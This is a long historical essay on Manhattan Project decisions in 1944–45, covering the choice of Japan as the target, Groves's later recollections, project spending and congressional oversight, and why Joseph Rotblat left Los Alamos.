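Roosevelt and Churchill discussed the bomb at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, in September 1944. The State Department's *List of Papers* dates their agreement 18 September, corrected to the 19th, and shows that the department printed it from a copy Churchill sent to Stimson in July 1945. *The Roosevelt-Churchill “Tube Alloys” Deal* (1944) has three clauses. "Tube alloys" was the British code name for atomic work.

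In the first clause of the Hyde Park aide-mémoire, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected a proposal, which Bohr had urged on both of them, to tell the world about the bomb and seek international control of it. They agreed that once a bomb existed they might "perhaps, after mature consideration" use it on Japan, with a warning that the bombing would continue until the Japanese surrendered. Under the second clause, full British and American collaboration for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it. The third clause called for enquiries into Bohr's activities. After meeting him, Roosevelt feared that he might alert the Soviets to the project.

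Germany does not appear in the agreement, and Makhijani reads this as confirmation that Japan was the target. A simpler explanation is that the two leaders could reasonably expect Germany to be out of the war before any bomb was ready. Allied armies had crossed France, and airborne troops had just landed in the Netherlands to open a way into Germany. The second clause also shows that the leaders expected the work to outlast the war with Japan, so they were no longer tying it to either enemy.

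The wording about Japan is cautious, and Roosevelt had not made up his mind. On 22 September he called Bush to the White House. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) records that Cherwell and Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, were also in the room. The next day Bush told Conant about a question he had left out of that record. According to *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (Bush, 1944), Roosevelt had asked whether they should use the bomb on the Japanese, or test it in America and only threaten them with it.

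Bush believed the question came up because Bohr had apparently suggested threatening Germany, an idea Bush considered futile. Only a few days after Hyde Park, Bush told Roosevelt that an empty threat would do harm and that the matter could wait, and Roosevelt agreed. By then Roosevelt was thinking mainly about Japan, but he had not decided whether to drop the bomb at all.

### The 509th Composite Group

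Meanwhile, the air force was forming a unit to drop the bombs, the 509th Composite Group. Isegoria's *It took years if not decades and centuries after their first use* (2025) reprints Groves's account of the preparations. In September 1944 the project fixed the outer shapes of one gun-type model and two implosion models so engineers could finish altering the B-29s. The first planes reached the group's commander, Colonel Paul Tibbets, at Wendover air base in Utah in October. Crews began dropping test bombs that month to see how they fell, and continued until 8 August 1945, two days after Hiroshima.

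In December 1944 the group's bomber squadron, the 393rd, went to Cuba for two months of training in long flights over water. Crews would need this training to reach Japan from a Pacific island, but would have little use for it flying to Germany from England. The training is better evidence of a Japanese target than the choice of the B-29, because the air force could have trained the same crews for either war. But it began too late to show what anyone intended in 1943.

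### The White House meeting of 30 December 1944

While the 393rd was training, Germany's counter-offensive in the west, the Battle of the Bulge, was delaying the Allied advance. On 30 December Groves and Stimson met Roosevelt. Groves brought a report that predicted a first bomb in early August 1945 and called for military planning to begin. He wrote on the report that Stimson and the president had approved.

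Almost twenty years later, Groves began to describe another part of the meeting, in which Roosevelt brought up the bombing of Germany. His versions differ, and neither record made at the time mentions the subject.

| Record | Date | What it contains about bombing Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Groves's memorandum of the meeting | 30 December 1944 | Nothing; it deals with diplomatic questions |
| Stimson's diary | 30 December 1944 | Nothing; it describes a 15-minute meeting, mostly on diplomacy |
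| Groves's memoirs | 1962 | Roosevelt wanted the bombs ready for Germany if the European war was still going on |
| Groves's interview with Fred Freed | About 1963 | Roosevelt asked whether Groves could bomb Germany as well as Japan, and Groves explained why it would be difficult |
| Groves's remarks in TIME | After he retired | Roosevelt was "perfectly prepared" to bomb Germany, and Groves promised that they could do it |

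In the interview, which Wellerstein quotes at length, Groves listed his objections to bombing Germany. He said the Germans had strong air defences and would do anything to bring down a new type of plane and study it. A small group of B-29s would therefore be lost on its first trip, and moving a large force to England would be a huge job. Using a British plane would annoy Arnold and turn the attack into a joint operation. Groves said he had told the president that they would bomb Germany if the war required it, but he had not given it much thought because he was sure Germany would be beaten first.

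Wellerstein finds Roosevelt's question believable and doubts that Groves would invent a conversation with the president. He is more suspicious of Groves's answer, which seems too carefully worked out for a quick reply. He suspects that Groves mainly did not want to be responsible for getting a bomb ready in time for Germany. Discussing the same interview in the notes of *The Most Awful Responsibility*, he warns readers to be very sceptical of Groves's recollections because they came so late and were so self-justifying.

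Roosevelt probably did ask the question in some form. A president worried by a setback might well ask it, and Groves reported it even though it fits poorly with his claim that the plan had always been to bomb Japan. The two records that omit the question do not disprove it, since a passing remark in a short meeting could easily go unrecorded, but they make it unlikely that Roosevelt gave an order. Wellerstein suggests another possible motive. Roosevelt was about to meet Stalin at Yalta in February and may have wanted to know whether he would have a bomb to bargain with.

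If Roosevelt did ask, he wanted to know whether the bomb could help win a war that was going badly, and was not thinking of it as a deterrent. The first bomb was due in August, so it could not help in Europe unless Germany held out much longer than the Allies expected.

### Did race decide the target?

Groves told TIME the story to answer the charge that Americans were willing to use the bomb on Asians but not on white Europeans. That gave him a reason to make Roosevelt sound eager to bomb Germany, so the story is weak evidence against the charge.

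Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, more than two months before the Trinity test, so the United States had no working bomb while it was at war with Germany. The Allies did not spare German civilians from other kinds of attack either. In February 1945 their bombers killed more than 20,000 people in Dresden.

Wellerstein found no sign of open racial reasoning in the discussions of targets, though he notes that racism seldom appears openly in such records and that American propaganda plainly dehumanised the Japanese. Fission had been discovered in Germany, and American intelligence had practical grounds for thinking that Japan could not build a bomb, so the committee's belief that Japan would learn less from a dud than Germany would need not have come from prejudice. Racism may have made it easier to bomb Japanese cities, but it isn't needed to explain why the target was not Germany.

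### "Always expected to be Japan"

In *Atomic Fission Bombs*, a memorandum for Stimson dated 23 April 1945, Groves wrote, "The target is and was always expected to be Japan" (Groves, 1945). He described the project's primary mission as developing bombs for use against Japan, and reported that the first men of the specially trained air group were about to leave for their overseas base.

Two days later he and Stimson took the memorandum to Truman for the new president's first full briefing on the bomb. The memorandum was 23 pages long, and the meeting lasted no more than 45 minutes. Truman kept interrupting and complained that he did not like to read papers. The target had already been chosen in the plan he received, and Groves had every reason to make it sound like long-standing policy.

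The sentence fairly describes the previous seven or eight months. In July 1944 the Joint Chiefs had approved a plan to invade the Japanese island of Kyushu in October 1945 and to attack Tokyo that December, according to another excerpt from Groves's memoirs in Isegoria's *American strategy was based upon the assumption that an invasion of the* (2025). They therefore expected Japan to still be fighting after the first bomb was due. Hyde Park and the training in Cuba also support this description.

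The claim that the bomb was always meant for Japan is wrong about 1943. Bush was then still comparing use against Japan with use against Germany, and the Military Policy Committee was preparing for a possible atomic exchange with Germany. Groves later told Freed that the plan had always been to use the bomb on Japan, partly because Germany would probably be beaten first. That explanation doesn't fit 1943 either, because the reason the committee gave that May was the risk of a dud. In his memoirs, Groves wrote that at the start the United States was not committed to using atomic weapons against anyone.

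"Expected" is weaker than "decided", and Groves may have meant only that he had never thought a bomb would be ready in time for Germany. In 1995 Makhijani called the evidence fragmentary and the May 1943 discussion a "blue-sky exercise", but the summary of Makhijani (2025), in *The Nuclear Road Not Taken*, states flatly that Germany "had been de-targeted in May 1943". His earlier wording fits the documents better, because they show an early preference for Japan as the target for the first bomb, which became a plan during 1944 as Germany weakened and the bomb fell behind schedule.

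### What the scientists believed

In February 1995 Makhijani asked several of the project's surviving scientists about the 1943 record. Bethe said he was "amazed" by the committee's choice not to use the bomb on Germany and by the reasons for it. He had believed that Germany was the first target until it surrendered. Glenn Seaborg, who had led the team that first isolated plutonium, remembered thinking much the same. "Certainly we thought in 1944 that Germany would be the target," he said, though he thought the feeling may have faded somewhat as Germany's defeat came closer.

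David Hawkins, who had been Oppenheimer's assistant and wrote the laboratory's wartime history, said that the scientists did not know of any such discussion. He and John Simpson, a group leader at the Met Lab, could not remember scientists talking about targets until well into 1945. Rotblat said that the scientists had never worried about a Japanese bomb and that nobody had thought of using their own bomb on Japan.

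The scientists were recalling events from fifty years earlier, and Makhijani had told them about the record in the course of an argument. Bethe spoke of a "decision", which is more than the minutes support. But the men had worked in different parts of the project, and their accounts agreed. Those accounts show that even senior scientists went on thinking about Germany after the president, the air force and Groves had turned to Japan. The May 1943 discussion had not been secret since at least 1962, when Hewlett and Anderson described it in their official history, but Bethe was still surprised to hear of it 33 years later.

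## How did money and organisation push the project on?

By the time Goudsmit read the Strasbourg papers, the Manhattan Project had already spent nearly three quarters of what it would spend before the Trinity test. The main plants had been built, though some barely worked, and finishing the job would cost far less than had already been spent. Anyone who still wanted a bomb for the war with Japan therefore had a sound financial reason to go on. The project's leaders also had a more personal reason, because if they stopped, they would have to explain to Congress why they had spent more than a billion dollars and had no weapon. Some of them clearly worried about this, but there is little evidence that the worry was decisive.

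### Spending and employment

*How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) traces the size of the workforce using a once-secret personnel report. In a comment, Groves's biographer Robert Norris added monthly spending figures from Hewlett and Anderson's official history. The table sums those figures, in millions of dollars.

| Year | Spent | Running total | Most expensive month |
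|---|---|---|---|
| 1942, from August | 16 | 16 | August (15, including earlier research) |
| 1943 | 345 | 361 | November (68) |
| 1944 | 939 | 1,300 | August (111) |
| 1945 | 610 | 1,910 | May (69) |
| 1946 | 281 | 2,191 | November (54) |

Employment peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, and spending peaked two months later. Both then fell, mainly because construction was ending. In April 1945 Groves still had about 32,000 construction workers at Oak Ridge, but Hanford had only about 6,500 workers, who ran the plant.

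The project had stopped growing by the time the news came from Strasbourg. Its monthly spending fell from $74 million in December 1944 to $47 million in July 1945. Spending in 1945 was highest in May, when Germany surrendered, but was still much lower than in August 1944. The work sped up in 1945 because the plants began to deliver, not because the army spent more. Spending continued after the war, when the project no longer had an enemy. More than 10,000 people left in September 1945, but the project still spent an average of $23 million a month through 1946.

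Most of the workers can't have done much to keep the project going, so any push to continue from within the organisation came from a small number of people at the top. About half a million people passed through the project before the end of the war, by Wellerstein's estimate, and few of them knew what they were making. About a fifth of the construction workforce at Hanford and a sixth at Oak Ridge left every month, and those who resigned mostly gave ordinary reasons such as illness, another job or bad living conditions.

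The project went far beyond its first budget. According to Wellerstein, Bush and Conant recommended a $400 million effort in 1942, while Atomic Archive puts the sum itemised in Bush's December report at $500 million. Spending passed $500 million in March 1944. A year later, Groves admitted to Stimson that nobody had been able to make even reasonable estimates, because nobody had done such work before.

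The United States could afford the bomb, which accounted for less than one per cent of the roughly $300 billion it spent on the war. The B-29 cost more, at about $3 billion, and Brookings calculates that the army spent over three times the bomb's cost on tanks. But unlike tanks, the bomb was untested, and most of the project's money had gone into a handful of factories with no other wartime use.

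### The plants in December 1944

*The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) breaks down the cost by site up to the end of 1945 and separates "plant" from "operations". The official history does not define these terms, but Wellerstein takes "plant" to mean construction and other one-off costs. The total is $1,890 million, about one per cent less than the sum of the monthly figures for the same period.

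| Site | Cost ($ million) | Share spent on plant | State in the winter of 1944–45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-25, Oak Ridge | 512 | 89% | Built, but still under test for leaks |
| Y-12, Oak Ridge | 478 | 63% | Running below its designed output |
| S-50, Oak Ridge | 16 | 68% | Almost complete, with a small output |
| Hanford | 390 | 87% | Construction "essentially complete" by April |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 50% | Still working on the implosion bomb |

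Y-12 used huge magnets to bend streams of uranium atoms, so that the lighter uranium-235 curved more sharply and landed in a separate receiver. The machines stood in rings called racetracks. Nine "Alpha" tracks did the first stage of separation and three "Beta" tracks did the second. Atomic Archive describes the tracks as unreliable but improving that winter. By the spring of 1945, Y-12 needed almost 22,000 workers to keep running, according to the Department of Energy (2013).

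K-25 pumped uranium gas through thousands of fine porous barriers, which let the lighter atoms through slightly faster. In the summer of 1944 the engineers still had no suitable barrier, and the plant was in danger of becoming what Atomic Archive calls "an expensive white elephant". By winter they had fitted the barriers and were checking for leaks, but they did not have the gas circulating properly until about March. The most expensive plant in the project had therefore contributed almost nothing when the Alsos mission reported that there was no German bomb.

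Hanford had also been in trouble that summer because it was short of uranium slugs, which fuel a reactor. Its construction was probably well advanced by December, since construction across the project had peaked early in the year.

In December 1944 K-25 was idle, Y-12 was unreliable and the implosion design might not work, but it would have been hard to choose what to close. The project's leaders had decided in December 1942 to build three major plants because they expected at least one method to fail. Groves told Stimson in 1945 that engineers had overcome great difficulties with every method, but that none had done so well that he could safely drop the others.

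Each Oak Ridge plant began as insurance against the failure of the others, but the plants came to depend on one another once engineers linked them in sequence. S-50, which separated uranium with heat, raised the share of uranium-235 to only 0.86 per cent. K-25 then raised it to 23 per cent, and Y-12 completed the enrichment. Closing K-25 would have left Y-12 with much poorer material to work on.

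As output improved over the winter, Groves also proposed another gaseous diffusion plant, K-27, and a fourth Beta track at Y-12, both to be completed by February 1946. In his April memorandum he forecast spending $195 million on construction in the year from July 1945, mainly to complete Oak Ridge, so by then he evidently treated expansion there as part of the programme.

Neither addition could help make the first bomb, which was due in August. They made sense for a long war with Japan, which many people expected to last until the summer of 1946, or for a stockpile afterwards. They were new spending, so money already spent could not justify them. They are better evidence that Groves was no longer building against Germany than the completion of the old plants is.

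### What would finishing have cost?

By 31 December 1944 the project had spent $1,300 million. This sunk cost should have played no part in the decision whether to continue, because the money was gone whether or not anyone made a bomb. From January to the end of July 1945 the project spent another $411 million. By then it had tested one bomb and had two more almost ready to drop.

The planner should therefore ask whether the bombs are worth $411 million, not whether they are worth the full $1,711 million. If *V* is the value of having them in time and *p* is the chance that they will work, continuing is worthwhile when *p* × *V* is greater than the remaining cost. With an even chance of success, the bombs must be worth at least $822 million. At the same odds, someone who knew the full cost in 1942 would have had to value them at more than $3.4 billion to justify starting. A government that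 valued them at $1 billion should have refused to begin, but should have carried on at the end of 1944.

The planner did not know that the remaining cost would be $411 million, and the forecasts were much higher. In April 1945 Groves expected to have spent $1,950 million by the end of June, but the actual figure was $1,664 million. He expected a total of $2,842 million if the war went on until June 1946. On that forecast, the planner in December would be deciding whether to spend another $1.5 billion, more than the project had spent by then.

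Even that was small beside the cost of the war, which was about $300 billion over 45 months, or more than $200 million a day. The $411 million would have paid for roughly two days of the war, and Groves's high forecast for about a week. A one-in-ten chance of ending the war 20 days early would have covered the $411 million. This estimate is very rough, because spending would not have stopped on the day of a surrender, and part of the $411 million would have been owed on cancelled contracts anyway. It also leaves out American and Japanese lives, which matter much more than the money. But a planner who ignored sunk costs completely and expected the war with Japan to last into the autumn could easily have decided to go on.

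The answer changes if the project's only purpose was to deter Germany, because *V* had then fallen almost to nothing by December 1944 and even $411 million was too much to spend. The same would hold for someone who thought Japan would surrender before August anyway. Past spending made the bomb cheap to finish, but it was not a reason to want one. The leaders already had a reason, because they had been planning a weapon to end the war since 1942.

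So the project's continuation is poor evidence that its leaders fell for the sunk-cost fallacy. Someone arguing that they had to go on because they had spent so much would have been better evidence.

### Orders without a stopping point

Groves's instructions did not depend on Germany. In October 1942, Stimson told him to build the bomb as fast as he could "so as to bring the war to a conclusion", and to save even a single day whenever possible (quoted in Bernstein, 1975, *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945*). Those orders gave Groves no reason to slow down when he heard about the Strasbourg papers, and nobody above him changed them.

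Groves's training had also taught him that delay could cost more than it saved. In an interview published by Voices of the Manhattan Project, he said that ordinary army officers had learned to scrutinise every hundred dollars, while engineers like himself had run river and harbour works where an idle dredge might cost $1,000 a day. He recalled an official who was holding up the plans for an army depot because a redesign would save $30,000. Groves told him that the wait had already cost $50,000 and that each further day cost about $5,000 more, and the official gave him the plans.

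This approach suits an urgent building job, but it is less useful for deciding whether the job should continue, because every pause counts as a loss. Groves told the story twenty years later, and it flatters him, but it fits how he ran the Manhattan Project. His bosses had chosen him to get things built and had not asked him to keep checking whether the United States still needed them.

Congress would normally have provided a check on the project, because it has to vote the money. Groves explained how the War Department got round this. It might ask for $55 million for a stated purpose that needed only $50 million, having arranged in advance that the other $5 million would go to the bomb. Some of the earliest money came from a surplus in construction funds. Committee leaders told the other members that it was all right and not to ask questions.

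By 1945 the project drew on two large accounts, one for the army's engineers and the other called "Expediting Production", and neither name revealed what the money was for. The secrecy had a military purpose, but it also meant that Congress never voted on an atomic bomb, so it did not have to ask each year whether the reasons for building one still held.

### Congress asks about waste

Members of Congress noticed that something very big was going on. Truman, then a senator, led a committee investigating waste in war production. The committee decided to visit the Hanford works, but the War Department refused. Makhijani quotes Truman's letter to Stimson of 10 March 1944, which said that responsibility for any waste an inquiry could have prevented "rests squarely on the War Department". At about the same time Congressman Albert Engel, who sat on the House subcommittee for military appropriations,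 insisted on seeing the project, but Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, talked him out of it.

Engel came back the next year, and Patterson described the trouble to Stimson on 25 February 1945 in the War Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945). Two weeks earlier, Patterson had asked another House subcommittee, in closed session, for permission to move other army money into "Expediting Production". He told them that the project was very secret, that the president had ordered it and that it was most important to winning the war. When they asked how much it had cost, he said $1.2 billion. They didn't object when he refused to answer several other questions.

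Patterson's figure of $1.2 billion was at least $168 million too low, since spending had reached $1,368 million by the end of January. He did not say where he got it. It was most likely out of date, as the running total had passed $1.2 billion in November 1944. His memorandum also put the workforce at 120,000, close to the peak of the previous June. He may instead have meant construction alone, but that had reached only $1,148 million by the end of March. Nothing suggests that he was trying to hide the difference, and a subcommittee that accepted $1.2 billion without a fight would probably have accepted $1.4 billion.

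Engel was angrier. On 24 February Patterson went to see him, taking Groves and Jack Madigan, a War Department official. Two friendlier congressmen, John Taber and Richard Wigglesworth, were also there. Patterson told them he did not know the nature of the project himself, but that Bush and other highly qualified people were behind it and the most capable companies in the country were doing the work. Engel replied that he had a duty to find out how the War Department was spending public money, and that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more.

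Engel wanted to know about land, roads and housing. Taber and Wigglesworth suggested showing him a rough breakdown of those costs, and Engel hinted that this might satisfy him, though he also very much wanted to see Oak Ridge. Patterson needed an answer by Tuesday night because the House was due to debate the money on Wednesday. He recommended giving Engel the breakdown. He also suggested that congressional leaders pick two senators and two congressmen known for their discretion to tour the main sites.

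Patterson was worried more about secrecy than about protecting a doubtful investment. He even thought Engel indiscreet for having dictated his letter of complaint to a stenographer. Engel did not know that the project was making a bomb, so he could ask whether the houses cost too much but not whether the bomb was still needed now that Germany had none.

### Did fear of failure drive the decisions?

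Other officials were thinking about what would happen if the bomb did not work. Groves recalled in his memoirs that Madigan, who had reported on the project, joked that Congress would not investigate it if it succeeded. "If it doesn't," Madigan said, "they won't investigate anything else." On 3 March 1945 James Byrnes, who oversaw the whole war economy as head of the Office of War Mobilization, warned Roosevelt in writing that the project would face "relentless investigation and criticism" if it failed.

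Makhijani uses these remarks to argue that by late 1944 the project had acquired its own momentum, independent of what Germany was doing. In his view, officials who had taken so much of the country's scarce labour and materials had to show that the bomb had a decisive effect on the war. The argument has some force, because a leader who stopped in December 1944 would immediately have faced the same angry questions as one whose bomb failed. Continuing offered a chance of avoiding those questions. That chance became more valuable to the people responsible as spending grew, even though the money already spent was irrelevant to what the country should do next.

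But Makhijani's evidence shows only that officials feared failure, not that this fear kept the project going. Neither Madigan nor Byrnes was responding to a proposal to stop. Congress had also begun complaining by early 1944, when the Allies could not yet rule out a German bomb, so its complaints were not a new pressure that replaced the German threat.

It is hard to find a decision that only this fear can explain. The war with Japan was enough to justify finishing the plants, and Groves expected K-27 to contribute to that war too. Bernstein gives momentum a smaller role. He argues that Roosevelt's circle had always assumed the bomb was a legitimate weapon for use in combat, that Truman inherited this assumption along with Roosevelt's advisers, and that the project's momentum made him less likely to question it. Ending the war quickly remained the main purpose.

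A defender of Makhijani could reply that people rarely write down that they are protecting their reputations, and that momentum would explain why nobody debated stopping. That is fair, but there would also have been no debate if the leaders simply wanted the bomb for Japan, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from the surviving papers. Fear of failure probably made stopping harder to imagine. It would have mattered more if the case for finishing had been weak, but in the winter of 1944 the men in charge thought the case was strong. Byrnes's worry may have had more effect later, when he sat on the Interim Committee and wanted the bomb used quickly.

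Byrnes's memorandum is also hard to reconcile with the idea that fear pushed everyone forward. He suspected that the project might be a scientific boondoggle, and his fear of a scandal led him to propose that a small group of outside scientists review it. He would probably not have suggested this if he had only wanted to protect the investment.

Stimson dealt with the proposal on 15 March, at his last meeting with Roosevelt. Stimson later published his diary entry for that day in his article on the decision to use the bomb, leaving out the name of the memorandum's writer. He thought the memorandum nervous and rather silly. He gave Roosevelt a list of the eminent scientists on the project, including four Nobel Prize winners. This showed that the project had excellent physicists, but Byrnes had asked for people from outside it. Roosevelt seems to have let the matter drop, and he died four weeks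 later.

An outside review might have found real problems, given the state of K-25 and the implosion bomb. The physicists on the panel probably would not have considered whether the United States still needed a bomb, because their job would have been to judge whether one could be made. Groves told Stimson in April that the best available scientists and industrial leaders had reviewed the key phases of the work throughout. They had also been assessing whether the methods would succeed.

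On 25 April 1945 Groves and Stimson had to explain the spending to Truman, who had warned Stimson about waste a year earlier. Truman was now president and would have to deal with any scandal. According to Groves's record of the meeting, which Wellerstein quotes, Truman "did not show any concern over the amount of funds being spent".

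## Why did Joseph Rotblat leave?

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left because he had wanted a bomb only to deter a German one. He wrote in *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 article "Leaving the Bomb Project", that when he learned the Germans had given up on building one, "the whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be". He asked to go home and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. The men who ran the project had no reason to stop, because they wanted a bomb for the war with Japan.

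That explanation is probably true, but it may not be complete. His wife was missing in Poland, and the head of the British team had work for him in Liverpool. Parts of his story also do not match the papers he left behind, and he told it forty years after he left. In 1989 he went over it again with the historian Martin Sherwin, and the transcript, the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, differs from the article in some useful ways.

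### Why he joined

In Warsaw in early 1939, Rotblat found that uranium nuclei give off neutrons when they split, and he saw that this might make a bomb possible. The Independent quotes him as saying, "My first reflex was to put the whole thing out of my mind". He was afraid that someone else would build one.

That April he moved to Liverpool to work under James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron. He gradually worked out much the same argument for a deterrent that Frisch and Peierls would make in 1940. In August he went back to Warsaw and showed his calculations to his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, who could see nothing wrong with them. Wertenstein would not tell Rotblat whether to work on a bomb, but said he would not do so himself.

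Rotblat had planned to bring his wife, Tola, back to England. She was recovering from appendicitis and her doctors thought she should not travel, so he returned alone, days before Germany invaded Poland. Poland's quick defeat overcame his scruples, and that autumn he took a plan for research on a bomb to Chadwick. He did not know that anyone else in Britain was thinking about one, and he later said he felt more responsible for the work than people who were asked to join, because he had started it on his own.

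Rotblat's reason for joining was narrower than most. He wanted the bomb only as a deterrent, and only for as long as Germany might have one.

Rotblat nearly didn't go to Los Alamos. The Americans would accept only British subjects on the British team, and he refused to change his nationality. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight* explains that he felt a duty to go home after the war and rebuild Polish science. The team left without him, but within about two weeks Chadwick had persuaded Groves to make an exception.

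### The dinner with Groves

Rotblat lodged with the Chadwicks when he first reached Los Alamos, and Groves often came to dinner there on his visits. One evening in March 1944, according to Rotblat, Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat was too shocked to answer, and Chadwick let the remark pass. Thousands of Russians were dying every day in the fight against Germany, and Rotblat felt that Groves was betraying an ally.

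Rotblat is the only witness to Groves's remark, and he was not sure of the exact words. In 1985 he wrote "the real purpose" but added that he was giving the meaning, not necessarily Groves's wording. In 1989 he told Sherwin that Groves had said "one purpose of this project". In e-mails near the end of his life, which The New York Review of Books drew on for an obituary, he again described Groves as giving the real reason for the bomb, but now the reason was only to keep the Russians in check. The 1989 version is much less startling than the others, because Groves could have said it while still thinking of the bomb mainly as a weapon for the current war.

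The historian Barton Bernstein questioned whether Rotblat had remembered the conversation accurately. Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, suggested that Groves might have been testing the loyalty of a foreigner. Bernstein replied that he could not dismiss this idea but was not ready to embrace it. In *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, Wellerstein (2012) does not find the remark implausible, but thinks there is something "too perfect" about it.

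Groves had the opportunity to make the remark. In a comment on Wellerstein's article, Norris used Groves's appointment book to show that he visited Los Alamos on 1–3 March and again on 25–29 March. Rotblat had been in Groves's Washington office on 25 February, so the second visit is more likely. This also means that Rotblat was wrong when he told Sherwin he had reached Los Alamos in January. Groves also held that opinion, since he testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the start. Rotblat had a feeling he had mentioned the remark at the time to one colleague, Martin Deutsch, but he wasn't certain.

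Groves probably said something about the Soviets that evening. Nobody can recover his exact words, so the story is poor evidence that he thought the Soviet Union was the bomb's main target.

The remark also explains less about Rotblat's departure than people often assume. He stayed for almost nine months after the dinner, and he told The New York Review's obituarist that the remark was not what finally made him leave. It mainly made him doubt what the bomb was for, and conversations with Bohr deepened the doubt. Bohr used to come to his room at eight in the morning to hear the BBC news on Rotblat's radio, and sometimes stayed to talk about the nuclear arms race he expected between East and West. Rotblat said he had never thought about the bomb in those terms before. He was now unhappy about the work, but he continued because the Germans might still be building a bomb.

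### What Chadwick told him

At Los Alamos, Rotblat had already concluded that Germany was very unlikely to build a bomb. In a 1998 interview, reproduced in Martin Underwood's *Joseph Rotblat* (2009), he recalled seeing how much effort the Americans were putting into theirs and how far they still were from finishing. He could not be sure, however, that the Germans would not find a shortcut.

Chadwick told Rotblat that intelligence showed the Germans were not working on a bomb. Within a few days, Rotblat said he wanted to leave.

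Rotblat dated this conversation to October 1944, which surprised Sherwin, because Goudsmit did not read the Strasbourg papers until December. When Sherwin asked whether he was sure, Rotblat said he could not forget the date, because it was when he made up his mind.

The New York Review's obituary writer assumed that the Strasbourg findings had gone from Groves to Chadwick and then to Rotblat. But Goudsmit's report was dated 8 December, and Rotblat sailed on the 24th after spending a few days in Washington. In less than two weeks, the news would have had to reach Los Alamos from France, and Rotblat would have had to ask for his release, answer a charge of spying, go to his farewell party and pack. An October date fits his account much better.

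If Rotblat was right about the date, he did not hear what the Alsos mission had found at Strasbourg. He more likely heard the long-standing British view that a German bomb was improbable. Chadwick was well placed to know that view because he had moved to Washington in the summer to head the British mission. He had also shared secret intelligence with Rotblat before. On an earlier visit, he had described strange structures that the Germans were building on the coasts of Normandy and Belgium. Some suspected that the Germans meant to fire radioactive material at London, and Chadwick asked Rotblat to work out whether it could do real harm. Rotblat calculated that the Germans could not make enough.

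Rotblat probably left on weaker evidence than Groves and Bush had by the end of the year. He trusted it because it came from a friend with access to intelligence and agreed with what he had already worked out. Few of his colleagues had such a friend. Norris believes Groves tried to limit the spread of the news about Germany to keep the scientists working.

### The dossier and the lost box

Chadwick did not want Rotblat to go and warned that his leaving would cause trouble with the Americans. As a member of the British team, Rotblat did not need Oppenheimer's permission, but army intelligence had to release him. When Chadwick raised the matter with Captain Peer de Silva, the security chief at Los Alamos, de Silva showed him a thick file on Rotblat.

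Agents who had followed Rotblat for months compiled the file. They believed he had arranged with a contact in Santa Fe to go back to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland and parachute in with the secrets of the bomb. They also accused him of leaving a blank cheque to pay for a communist cell.

Rotblat had in fact been meeting a woman in Santa Fe, whom the museum's profile names as Elspeth Bobbs. He told Sherwin that he had been helping a young woman in distress and had let Chadwick know each time he went. The visits still broke a security rule. But the agents' reports gave dates and places, and he could show that he had been somewhere else. De Silva admitted that the file was worthless. Later FBI records support Rotblat's account. When agents found the woman in California in 1950, she denied the story. Nobody had ever cashed the cheque he had left to pay for goods unavailable in wartime Britain.

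De Silva still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. They agreed with Chadwick that Rotblat would say he was worried about his wife.

Before he left, Rotblat packed what he said were all his documents, including research notes and letters, in a box his assistant had made. Chadwick helped him put it on the train from Washington to New York. When Rotblat arrived a few hours later, the box was gone, and he never got it back. Some people suspect that de Silva took it to keep the papers from the Soviets.

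The story of the box is the weakest part of Rotblat's account. Underwood, in *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013), found that papers in Rotblat's archive were inconsistent with some of what he had written. The archive holds papers from Los Alamos, which Rotblat should not have had if all of them were in the box. Underwood thought there were many. The archive's catalogue, Cambridge University Library's *Nuclear physics and medical physics research, 1937*, lists only "a small group of papers" from his work there in 1944, but these still need explaining.

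Rotblat may have acquired some of the Los Alamos papers legitimately after the war. Chadwick wanted him to collate the nuclear data that British scientists were bringing home from America, so other people's papers could have reached him in Liverpool. That would not explain his own personal papers. Perhaps he put less in the box than he remembered.

The box is a reason not to rely on his memory for details, though it has no bearing on why he left. His recollections about Japan are another reason. In 1995 he told Makhijani that nobody at Los Alamos had thought of using the bomb on Japan. But Pugwash History quotes him as remembering that, before he left, he and his colleagues used to discuss demonstrating it to the Japanese.

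### Conscience, family and Chadwick's plans

Rotblat admitted to Sherwin that the cover story was "partly true". Tola's last letter had come in December 1939, and he had since heard nothing about her fate. In March 1945 his brother-in-law wrote that the Nazis had murdered her at the Belzec extermination camp. In the 1985 article Rotblat told readers that he had left out the "extraneous personal elements" of the story, and that this did not make them unimportant.

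By the autumn of 1944, Rotblat had been worried about Tola for five years, so that worry does not easily explain why he asked to leave then. It may have become more pressing as the Soviet army pushed the Germans out of Poland and he had more hope of getting news. What Chadwick told him about Germany explains the timing better. But both were reasons to return to Europe, so he never had to choose between them, and he may not have known how much each one mattered.

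Brown's 2012 biography adds the less flattering possibility that people running the project also wanted Rotblat gone. As Wellerstein describes the argument, the British had brought several French scientists into the project in Canada, and after the liberation of France these scientists wanted to go to Paris to see Joliot-Curie, their old boss and a known communist. This alarmed Groves, and by December 1944 he and the British were quarrelling about it. Chadwick could simplify his own position by removing anyone who was not British from his team, and Rotblat was still a Polish citizen.

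The quarrel may well have made it easier for Rotblat to leave, but it is less convincing as his reason for leaving. If he asked to leave in October, he did so before the dispute reached a crisis, and he remembered Chadwick trying to talk him out of it. Rotblat is the only source for both points, though, and he had good reason to prefer a version in which he made the decision.

Chadwick also came to see "very obvious advantages" for British nuclear physics in Rotblat's return to Liverpool, according to a letter quoted in *The physicist who fought war and cancer* (Brown, 2025). Rotblat knew more about cyclotrons than anyone then in England and had a great deal of information about the equipment at Los Alamos and Chicago.

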